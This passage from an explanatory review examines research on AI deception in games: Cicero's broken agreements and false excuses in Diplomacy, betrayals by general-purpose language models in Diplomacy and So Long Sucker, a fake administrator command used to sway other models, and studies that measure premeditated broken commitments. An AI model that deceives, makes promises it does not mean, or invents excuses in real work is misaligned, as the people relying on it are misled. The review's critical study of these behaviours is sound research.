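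In other cases, Cicero broke agreements that it may have meant to keep at first. As France, it agreed with England to keep a zone demilitarised, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. This reply is weak evidence of the real reason, because the planner gave the language model moves to write about without the reasons for them.

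Meta's team had defended Cicero along these lines in 2022, before Park and colleagues published their criticism. Mike Lewis, another of its developers, wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched its plans at the time, but that those plans sometimes changed. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, also said that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

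The distinction is real, and Cicero could plausibly have changed plans often, because it recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on the dispute, concedes that Cicero could have changed its plan between the North Sea messages, so that each one was accurate when sent. But the essay calls this an absurd way to judge deception, because England was misled whatever happened inside the program.

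Two other explanations are possible. The language model may have contradicted the plan, and the filter may have missed it. Or the filter may not have covered the promise, because Cicero promised to defend England only if someone invaded, and an intent lists moves without conditions. None of these explanations requires a hidden plan to win England's confidence. To choose between them, researchers would need to compare each message with Cicero's plan at the time.

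Even if Cicero never lied when making a promise, it often failed to tell the other player when its plans changed, as an honest partner would. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player whom *AI Finds A Way* quotes on Diplodocus, also helped develop Cicero. He recalls that once Cicero had decided to attack or annoy a player, it stopped writing to them, because the filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its plan. Brown and colleagues describe a milder filter, which dropped only the three worst of eight candidate messages in sensitive situations, so several filters together may have caused the silences.

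On the next turn, Cicero often apologised and claimed that it hadn't seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from people, who often write the same thing after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, and the player often kept cooperating, unless Cicero used it on them repeatedly.

A change of plan can't explain this excuse, because the excuse is a false statement about the past. Nor can it explain the oddest case that Park and colleagues found. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Brown and colleagues knew that the language model invented details about its personal life, and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The intents controlled only what Cicero claimed about moves, so they didn't prevent such inventions.

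Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, whether or not the program has beliefs or intentions of its own. By that definition, Cicero's false excuses and silences count as deception if they were systematic and helped it win. The examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often, or whether it did so more than a human player would.

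### Comparing plans, messages and orders

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games. Each had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero playing the other powers. The people knew at least one opponent was a program but had to guess which.

Before each round of talks, the human players entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents. A parser then translated the messages into a structured form called abstract meaning representation, from which a program extracted the moves that a player had promised or suggested. The researchers compared these moves with the orders that players submitted.

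They counted a broken commitment when a player said it would make a move, or agreed to make one, and then didn't order it. They counted successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that had not been in its original plan. Players tried to persuade each other in about 8 per cent of messages. The results were:

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Success rate of persuasion |
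|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans were more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence on deception is weaker than the percentages suggest. Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player as people did, which lowers its deception rate per message. Per player, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game and people broke about 1.4. The rates also cover all messages, including greetings and questions, so they don't show what share of promises either side kept.

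The detector was also unreliable. When the researchers checked a sample, only 51 per cent of the broken commitments it had flagged were real, and it had missed 29 per cent of the real ones. It couldn't detect false promises of a general alliance, because they don't specify a move. It also counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments if the player didn't announce them. The study suggests that Cicero broke its word about as often as people did, or less often, but it can't show whether Cicero meant its promises when it made them.

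The human players, however, marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, at least about each other. People labelled 45 of their own messages to other humans as lies, but the recipients spotted only five.

People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other, labelling 273 of their messages to it as lies, about 5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. This belief was reasonable, because Cicero's planner did not model relationships over the game.

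Players also recognised Cicero as a bot much more easily than in 2022. By the end of a game, they identified it with an F-score of 0.81 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed bots and humans mistaken for bots. Some of the cooperation Cicero received in the 2022 league may therefore have depended on players believing it was human.

### Tactics or talk?

At least one copy of Cicero came out ahead of the human players in 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places, so if all players had been equally strong, they would have won about 14 games on average. The gap in supply centres was widest for Austria, where Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 and people with 1.0. For Italy, which has to coordinate its armies and fleets carefully, the averages were only 4.1 and 3.9.

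To find out how much the messages contributed, Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. In some games the three wrote normally, in others only their messages about game actions were delivered, and in the rest the software replaced their messages with random ones from old human games. Copies limited to messages about game actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than those with random messages, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia made a larger difference of 2.8 supply centres.

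Because of these results and Cicero's low success rate in persuading people, the researchers credit its wins to tactics more than communication. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, that what Cicero says over a game is "garbage", and attributed its strength to its exposure to a great deal of Diplomacy and its ability to choose moves.

The case for tactics is good, but games among copies of Cicero can't show that talking to people was useless. The copies were the hardest players to persuade, and they shared the same planner, so they could predict one another fairly well without talking. A human ally may need a message to understand a plan, or may refuse to work with a player who never writes. A direct test would compare a silent Cicero with a talking one in games against people.

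### What strong players think of lying

Expert players tend to think lying quickly loses its effect. Zijlstra says it has to be done sparingly to be effective, because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar again. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who also worked on Cicero, considers betrayal a poor option and feels he has failed when forced into it. He thinks Cicero got clearly better results when it was honest and worked with its allies over the long term.

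Both helped build Cicero, and neither describes a controlled comparison of an honest version with a deceptive one. But Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, similarly says that most elite players avoid lies and that "top level players pick their moments to be ruthless". The players whom Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited also reported lying to each other only sparingly.

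A player can also betray someone without lying. In the no-press game that Zijlstra recalls playing as Austria, friendly signals from Diplodocus eventually persuaded Zijlstra to leave a few weak points. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

Nolen's reason for honesty is that reputations follow players from one tournament to the next. Cicero's opponents in 2022 couldn't see who was behind each power, so a player it betrayed in one game could not recognise it in another. Any benefit from Cicero's honesty therefore had to come within a single game, which lasted at most eight game years.

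## How do general-purpose language models make and betray alliances?

General-purpose language models can play whole games of Diplomacy without special training. They propose alliances readily and often don't do what they promised. In the main study, four models from mid-2025 broke roughly a third to a half of the promises that an automated judge found. It is unclear how many of these were betrayals, because the models also make mistakes with orders they mean to carry out. In So Long Sucker, a game in which every alliance has to end, one model won most of the long games whether or not players could send messages.

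### How a language model plays Diplomacy

In Cicero, a planner chose the moves and a language model wrote messages about them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) gives both jobs to an ordinary language model. A program called a harness describes the game to the model in words and turns its replies into messages and orders. For each province the model occupies, the description lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units, and the nearest supply centres it doesn't control, with the shortest route to each. It also lists legal orders. If the model writes an invalid order, the harness prompts it again, and if that fails, makes the unit hold.

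Before each set of moves, the models exchange three rounds of messages, privately or with everyone. Each model then writes a private summary of what it has agreed to do and whether it intends to do it. It also rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). Duffy and colleagues' published instructions state that the model won't see the full conversation when it writes its orders. An agreement can therefore fail because the model decides to break it or because the model leaves it out of the summary.

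Full games are expensive to run and their results vary a lot, so the researchers also use a method called Critical State Analysis. They save a position at an important moment, then replay that one phase 30 to 120 times with something changed, such as the instructions. This takes about an eightieth of the text needed for the same number of full games. If researchers continued each replay for several turns, the method could also provide the missing test of whether accepting an agreement leads to later cooperation.

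### Which models did best

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Games ended by 1925 at the latest. The score adds the years France survived, its final number of centres and, if it won, the number of years left. A France that reaches 1925 with 16 centres and no win scores 41 (25 years, counting from 1900, plus 16 centres).

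OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 40.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5. The small Gemma 3 12B scored lowest, at 29.4. The margins of error are about 3 points either way, so the leading models are too close to rank. The scores also measure only how well each model did against six weak opponents.

The other powers rated o3 well for a player of its size, and Kimi K2 much less well. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether o3's good relations hurt its results by making it reluctant to attack its friends. When they ran the games again without messages, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. This would suggest that having allies did hurt o3, but going by the paper's significance tests, the change of about 2.5 points has a standard error of roughly 2.8, so it could easily be chance.

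As most models gained centres, they increasingly rated the other powers as enemies, while the other powers' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. So when these models were winning, they turned against their partners first, at least in their notes.

### Counting broken promises

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read France's messages and sorted the promises into four types: defence, such as a non-aggression pact; neutrality, or staying out of a conflict; joint attacks; and support for another power's units. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared each promise with France's next orders. The percentages broken were:

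| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Across all types of promise, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share, 35.2 per cent, and Kimi K2 the largest, 51.2 per cent. All four models broke promises to attack or give support far more often than promises to stay neutral. The researchers suggest that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of their promises and break the ones that would most limit their freedom.

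A simpler explanation is that a model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but can give support only by writing a correct order. In the benchmark games, the engine rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders. The standard instructions list the ways a model can support its own units, but the model has to work out how to support anyone else's. The judge counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so if Germany tried to support Austria's attack on Warsaw but got the order wrong, the judge could record a betrayal. The judge also checks only the next set of orders, so it can't properly score a promise made in the spring about the autumn.

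Broken promises to leave another player alone are better evidence of betrayal, because even a clumsy player can keep such promises. Kimi K2 does look less reliable than Gemini 2.5 Flash on this measure. It broke 49 per cent of its defence promises, while Gemini broke 19 per cent. But eight games per model is a small sample, and nobody compared the judge's labels with human judgements. The reliability test compared only three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings. They agreed on 84 per cent of 50 messages, but copies of one model can agree and all be wrong. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked their own detector by hand, only about half of the broken commitments it had flagged were real.

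Duffy and colleagues also describe two games in which Kimi K2 behaved very differently. As France, it threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, with war unless Italy pulled back two armies. Italy complied, and France later invaded anyway. As Turkey, Kimi K2 gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia in exchange for a ceasefire, and Russia immediately attacked Ankara. The researchers think Kimi K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. Two selected games can't establish this, especially since Kimi K2 played different countries in different positions.

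### Talking an enemy round

Critical State Analysis gave a cleaner test of persuasion. The researchers set up a game position in 1920 in which all six other powers, played by Mistral Small, rated Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve these ratings, using a method the researchers assigned: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake command from an administrator. They ran each method 20 times for each of the three models that played Turkey.

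The fake command moved a power's rating away from "enemy" 31 per cent of the time, and lies did so 11 per cent of the time. Lies and apologies worked better than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success without the fake command.

These ratings measure stated trust, and Duffy and colleagues don't report whether the powers that softened towards Turkey also stopped attacking it. Mistral Small was the only model targeted, and a stronger one might not believe a fake administrator.

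### The stories about personalities

Most people who know of this project know it through claims that the paper doesn't test. Duffy introduced it in an essay for Every, an online publication. The launch page for *AI Diplomacy* called o3 a "master manipulator" and said that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when losing. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy* reported that "ChatGPT 3.0", apparently o3, lured Claude away from Gemini 2.5 Pro with the prospect of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude. Lacort and Alfaro, writing for Xataka On, said the contest had revealed the models' "algorithmic personalities".

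The promise counts include neither o3 nor any Claude model. The closest evidence on Claude comes from the ratings, where Claude Opus 4 was the only model that didn't rate others more harshly when it grew. That fits the story, but a model's ratings of others don't measure its own moves. The good ratings that o3 received would fit an honest ally as well as an undetected liar.

A model's style of play also depends heavily on its instructions. When Duffy and colleagues told models that holding never wins, the share of hold orders from Mistral Small fell from 59 to 24 per cent, and Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine. Because a few sentences of instruction can change a model's play this much, its apparent personality may not be a stable trait.

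### How players talk

Researchers can measure how players negotiate even if promises are hard to score. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examines eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. The researchers used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to label the messages from about 4,000 human games.

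Three of the researchers checked the labels by labelling 128 messages themselves. Their agreement with each other was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's labels matched theirs moderately well on average, and better than those of paid crowd workers did. The model was worst at recognising personal thoughts.

People who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves, at 0.24, and weakest for personal thoughts, at 0.13. Even the strongest correlation is modest, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. Programs that used the messages to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers with the same number of centres.

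Li and colleagues argue that discussing moves works because sharing a specific plan means giving something up, and because such plans are hard to fake. But a player can write a detailed false plan without giving anything up. Apologies, compliments and reasoning all show the same pattern, which is also suspicious, because keen players may write more and play better. The researchers adjusted for message length, which deals with part of this problem but not with differences in skill or effort.

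Three small models, of 8 to 24 billion parameters, then wrote replies to people's messages from 1,000 points in these games. All three differed from humans in how often they offered personal thoughts or reassurance. A version of Llama trained for reasoning in mathematics and coding was furthest from human style, and differed most in discussing moves and sharing information. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who went on to gain centres brought all three models closer to human style. None of the models played a game, so the study can't show whether a more human style wins more allies or more games.

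### A game that rewards betrayal

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players take turns adding coloured chips to piles, and a player whose chip matches the one beneath it captures the pile. Players need allies to survive because anyone who runs out of chips must get some from the others or drop out, but only the last player left wins.

The January 2026 experiment in *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* recorded 15,736 decisions over 162 games. In 146 of those games, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B played one another. Gemini won 9 per cent of short games, with three chips per player, and 90 per cent of long games, with seven. The article attributes this difference to manipulation, which it says is more useful in longer games.

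The full results, in Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, don't support that explanation. The percentages of games won were:

| Model | Short, silent | Short, talking | Long, silent | Long, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3 | 34.9 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4 | 32.6 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The headline result compares short games without messages to long games with them. In games without messages, Gemini's share of wins still rises from 9 per cent in short games to 70 per cent in long ones, so most of its advantage in long games can't come from lying in conversation.

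Talking may still have helped. In short games, Gemini won 9 per cent of the time without messages and 35 per cent with them. The rise from 70 to 90 per cent in long games is weak evidence, because the percentages appear to come from only ten games with messages and ten without, so the difference would be two games.

The evidence of false promises is more useful as examples than as a count. Models could write private thoughts, and in one game Gemini privately planned to eliminate Yellow with Blue's help and then betray Blue, while telling Yellow that they could both win. In other games it offered to hold players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them later, and then announced that the bank had closed. Gemini at least broke its promise by keeping the chips, though according to the article it never technically lied.

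The experiment counted 107 cases in which private thoughts contradicted public messages. It attributed nine of these to GPT-OSS, which never recorded a private thought, so the count must contain mistakes. Its count of 237 "gaslighting phrases" for Gemini includes every time Gemini wrote "look at the board", "obviously", "as promised" or "you're hallucinating", whether or not it was right. A reader who played against the models found that Kimi K2 kept making up who held which chips, so Gemini may sometimes have had good reason to say an opponent was hallucinating.

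In the other 16 games, four copies of Gemini played one another. They never mentioned an alliance bank and talked constantly about taking turns. The article concludes that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. It cites the fact that each copy won about 25 per cent of the games, but four copies of one model must average 25 per cent however they treat one another. The bank came up only 23 times in the mixed games, possibly in just a few of them, and copies of one model may take turns simply because they write alike.

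All of this comes from one author, who published it in a forum post and on a website, without margins of error. Readers objected that a contest with win rates of 90, 10, 0 and 0 per cent was not very competitive, and suggested a tournament with more models. Another reader distrusted the results because the project felt machine-made. The author replied that language models had helped write the web page, but ordinary programs ran the games and collected the data.

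People then played against three models at a time. According to the later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, people won 88.4 per cent of 605 completed games, and Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7 per cent of the games it played. Gemini did about as well as the other models, since an even split of the remaining 11.6 per cent would give each of the three about 3.9 per cent. The models mostly attacked one another, which helped the human player. In 12 games, people tried fake commands like the one that had worked on Mistral Small, but no model obeyed.

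### Newer models and other games

The models in these Diplomacy and So Long Sucker games date from 2025 or earlier. Contests with newer models have mostly used games in which players cannot betray an ally.

In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), four players bid for animals and can bluff with worthless money cards, but they don't form alliances. The study tested seven cheaper models from 2025 and early 2026. Gemini 3 Flash came first, winning 73 per cent of its games in the main comparison, while the other six models ranked below a simple program that keeps track of cards. Gemini's success in a game without alliances is another reason to attribute its wins in So Long Sucker to general skill.

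In two-player games, where the only other player is an enemy, models make threats and promises they don't mean. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found this when GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game with free messages, 28 per cent of the messages that losing models sent near the end contained threats they couldn't carry out. GPT-5.5 ranked first in that game and was unbeaten, but it played only seven matches.

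The best evidence on models from late 2026 comes from *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), in which models played Blood on the Clocktower, a party game that secretly assigns each player to a good or an evil team. The evil players know one another and must hide which of them is the Demon, while the good players try to work out whom to execute. Patel saw some models run elaborate conspiracies together and others reason together to expose them. Earlier models were worse at exposing deception. In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) found that GPT-4o deceived others well but was itself easily deceived, though the study had only ten runs per model.

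*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished 430 Elo points above Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 over 386 games of Clocktower. In a two-player game, that gap would mean winning about 92 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra is clearly good at lying for its team. But players don't choose their teams, and teammates win or lose together, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat an ally it could profit from betraying.

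### What a betrayal in a game says about conduct elsewhere

Winning So Long Sucker requires betraying allies, and an evil player in Clocktower has to lie. In the Diplomacy harness, each model has instructions to seek world domination and "expand aggressively". An honest person, or a model that would never cheat a customer, might lie in all three games.

Suppose that 20 per cent of models would break promises in real work, and that 95 per cent of those models would betray an ally in a game like this, as would 90 per cent of the others. Seeing a model betray an ally then raises the chance that it would break promises at work from 20 per cent to only 21 per cent, because nearly every model would betray an ally in the game.

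*When Agents Lie* found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost always depart from its announcements in another.

Researchers can learn more by changing what a model is allowed to do while keeping the rest of the situation the same. Sajja and colleagues did this with their catering contracts by telling models not to be the first to break one. Breaches became much rarer, which suggests that many of the earlier ones came from models taking "maximise your utility" as permission to break contracts. A breach despite that instruction was stronger evidence against a model.

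A model can evidently be very good at lying in a game and still stay within its limits on a test of ordinary work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model that led at Clocktower, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the test doesn't involve promises to another party, and results from one model aren't enough to establish whether lying in games is related to exceeding limits at work.

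To test whether betrayals in games warn of broken promises at work, researchers could have many models make the same promise in a game and in a realistic job, where someone relies on it and breaking it would save the model effort. The warning would be useful if the models that broke the promise most often in the game also broke it most often in the job.

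## When do language-model agents keep the promises they announce?

The same language model can keep most of its announced promises in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Much depends on what an agent can gain by breaking its word, whether the other players can respond, and how the researchers word the task. A broken promise can also be harmless to the other players, or even help them.

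Promises in Diplomacy are hard to score because players word them loosely and make mistakes in their orders. Researchers have therefore also used small games in which each announcement names a single action, so a program can check whether the agent took it.

### Plan, announcement and action

In the main experiment of this kind, *When Agents Lie*, five agents play a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first writes a private plan that includes the action it intends to take. The agents then announce their actions one after another, so later speakers know what earlier ones have said. Finally, each agent sees its own plan and everyone's announcements and chooses its real action, which doesn't have to match what it announced.

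After the round, all the agents see who did what, and each rates its trust in the others from 1 to 5. Each agent sees these ratings again, with a short comment on each player, when it plans the next round. The published prompts tell agents to maximise their outcome, but nothing in them indicates before the first round that more rounds will follow.

Commitment breaking means taking an action other than the one announced. A break counts as premeditated if the announcement also differed from the private plan. An agent that plans to order an expensive dish, announces a cheap one and then orders the expensive one has premeditated the break. If it had also planned to order the cheap dish, the break would count as impulsive. The premeditation rate is

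(broken commitments where the announcement differed from the plan) / (all broken commitments).

The table gives the percentage of commitments that each model broke in groups made up only of that model, with the premeditation rate in brackets:

| Game | Rule for five players | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a cheap or an expensive dish, then split the bill equally | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
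| El Farol Bar | Going out pays 10 if at most two go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish; everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.2 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteers get 0 and the rest get 1; all get −5 if nobody volunteers | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Public Goods | Put 0 to 5 tokens in a pool, which grows by half and is split equally | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
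| Weakest Link | Choose an effort from 0 to 5; score 3 × the lowest effort − 2 × your own | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 | 25.0 (75) |

Every model's rate of broken promises varies widely. Only Claude had a rate of 0 per cent, and its highest was 61.9 per cent. Llama had the highest rate of any model, 98.6 per cent.

Claude's perfect record came in Weakest Link, a game that offers little temptation to break an announcement. If everyone has announced an effort of 5, an agent that cuts its effort by one saves 2 points and loses 3. Keeping an announcement there is weak evidence of what an agent would do if breaking it raised its score. Keeping commitments also didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-5.2 kept about 85 per cent of its commitments in Weakest Link but scored only 0.62 on average, compared with Claude's 5.

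In 13 of the 17 model-game pairs where a model broke any commitments, most of the broken commitments were premeditated. The exceptions are GPT-5.2 in El Farol Bar, Llama in Tragedy of the Commons, and GPT-5.2 and Claude in Volunteer's Dilemma. In all three games the best action depends on what the others do, and every agent except the last to speak hears some announcements after making its own. An agent that has offered to volunteer may then hear two others offer, decide it isn't needed, and break its word without having planned to lie.

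### Breaking a promise without exploiting anyone

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner who orders it and adds 2 to the bill, while an expensive one is worth 10 and adds 8. If all five order the cheap dish, each scores 5 − 2 = 3. If all order the expensive dish, each scores 10 − 8 = 2. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 in value and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, or 1.2, for a net gain of 3.8. Each of the other diners also pays 1.2 more.

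GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly all their commitments in this game, but the GPT agents averaged a payoff of 2.00 and the Llama agents 2.99. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while the Llama agents did the reverse. By breaking its word, each Llama agent gave up 3.8 and saved each of the others 1.2. Since all five did this, each ended up 4 × 1.2 − 3.8 = 1 better off than if everyone had kept their word. It is unclear why the Llama agents would announce the expensive dish.

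The Llama and GPT agents broke their commitments at almost the same rate, but an agent exploits another player only if it gains at that player's expense. Llama's false announcements came with cheaper dinners for everyone. The GPT agents tried to profit at one another's expense, but none came out ahead because they all did it.

The agents' trust ratings don't capture the difference either. On average, Llama agents rated each other 1.07 out of 5 and GPT agents 1.17. The scale measures whether a player follows through on what it announces, so an agent can get the lowest rating for being more generous than it said it would be.

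False promises can also do harm without benefiting the agents that make them. In the first round of Volunteer's Dilemma, every Llama agent scored −5, which means that none volunteered. Nearly all had said they would volunteer, since 98 per cent broke their commitments. Each may have counted on the others to keep their word. Every Claude agent also scored −5 in that round, after 60 per cent had offered to volunteer.

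### What changes over ten rounds

*When Agents Lie* describes four patterns in how often agents break their commitments from round to round. Some rates start high and stay there, as with GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma (90 to 100 per cent) and Llama in El Farol Bar (95 to 100 per cent). Others drop sharply after the first round, as when Claude broke every commitment in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. Others fall gradually, as Claude's did in Tragedy of the Commons (from 95 to 41 per cent) and Llama's did in Weakest Link (from 72 to 10 per cent). Finally, GPT-5.2's rate in Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10 per cent in the first round to 33 per cent in the fourth, and stayed near there.

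When agents break fewer promises over time, their payoffs often show that they are not cooperating more. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's score stayed at about 2.00, so its agents were still ordering the expensive dish and had only stopped saying they wouldn't. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent of its commitments in the first round and 5 per cent in the last. Its average payoff in the last round was 5.03, close to the 5 that each player scores if nobody contributes, so it had learned to announce honestly that it would give almost nothing.

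Claude became more honest and more cooperative in Public Goods. Its average payoff rose from 5.00 in the first round to 6.07 in the last. If every player contributes x tokens, each scores 5 − x + 1.5x = 5 + x/2, so Claude's average contribution rose from zero to about two tokens out of five.

The paper suggests that the rate rose in Volunteer's Dilemma because GPT-5.2 learned to free-ride on agents willing to volunteer. However, its average payoff fell unevenly from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last, because more groups ended up with no volunteer.

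### When models with different habits meet

The researchers also placed one or two agents of one model among agents of another. In the Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82, while the GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

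*When Agents Lie* attributes this to a mismatch in how the models interpret announcements. On this account, Llama treats them as binding, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding and order the expensive dish whatever anyone has announced, leaving Llama to pay for part of their dinners. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, did not protect Llama, whose average fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. An agent that relies on announcements could well do worse when it hears more of them.

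The payoffs show how often Llama gave way. Everyone at the table pays the same share of the bill, so ordering the expensive dish always scores 5 more than ordering the cheap one. When Llama announced first, its payoff was 1.55 lower than GPT-5.2's, which means it ordered the cheap dish 31 percentage points more often. With Claude the gap was 2.60, or 52 percentage points. The majority's payoffs imply that they almost always ordered the expensive dish, so Llama ordered the cheap one in about a third of rounds among GPT agents and about half among Claude agents.

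In all-Llama groups, Llama nearly always ordered the cheap dish, even though the others had announced expensive orders. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Llama treats announcements as binding. Llama may instead have a habit of ordering the cheap dish, which it only partly drops among less cooperative diners. Either explanation would produce a gap in the first round. Researchers could test which is right by placing Llama in groups that differ only in what the other diners announce.

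The result for a lone Llama agent reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents. The Llama agents averaged 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other. Both ordered the expensive dish and scored within 0.01 of 2.00 points in every mix. According to the paper, about 90 per cent of their announcements were false in the first round, but by the fourth both announced their expensive orders truthfully. The averages over all ten rounds suggest that this shift to truthful announcements happened mainly where Claude was in the majority. When one GPT agent announced first among four Claudes, the agents broke 10 to 21 per cent of their commitments, depending on the model. When one Claude announced first among four GPT agents, they broke 44 to 66 per cent.

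The largest payoff gaps arose in El Farol Bar, although the paper's discussion calls them minimal. A lone Claude among four Llamas averaged 7.40 when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last, while the Llamas averaged 0.04. In all-Llama groups, agents announce that they are going out and then stay home. If they did the same here, Claude would have found the bar empty and earned 10 points in most rounds. This did not lower the Llamas' payoffs, since they also average about zero among themselves.

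A payoff gap alone doesn't establish exploitation. It helps to compare what the losing agents earn with what they would earn playing only among themselves. By that test, Llama agents were exploited in the Diner's Dilemma, where they averaged 2.99 among themselves but only 1.95 when a Claude agent that announced first took one of the five seats.

### Who gains from a broken promise?

Four of the same researchers sorted broken promises by their effects in a companion study of single-round games. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on the same six games with three to five players. They classified each broken promise by whether the agent gained and whether the group suffered. The last column shows how often the models broke a promise in each way when the situation allowed it:

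| Type | The agent | The group | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | gains | is no worse off | One of two announced volunteers drops out | 72.9% |
| Selfish | gains | is worse off | A diner announces cheap and orders expensive | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not gain | is better off | A diner announces expensive and orders cheap | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not gain | is no better off | An agent overfishes and the lake collapses | 19.3% |

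So the models were more willing to break a promise when breaking it left the group no worse off. But the categories are based on what happens if everyone else keeps their word. If the two announced volunteers both drop out because each relies on the other, both breaks count as "win-win", yet everybody gets −5. Something like this may have happened to the Llama agents in the first round of Volunteer's Dilemma.

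Overall, the models broke 56.6 per cent of their promises, from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers assigned these promises rather than letting the models make their own. Each model received a short description of what it and the others had announced, and then chose an action. The scenarios paired every possible announcement by the model with every relevant combination of announcements by the others.

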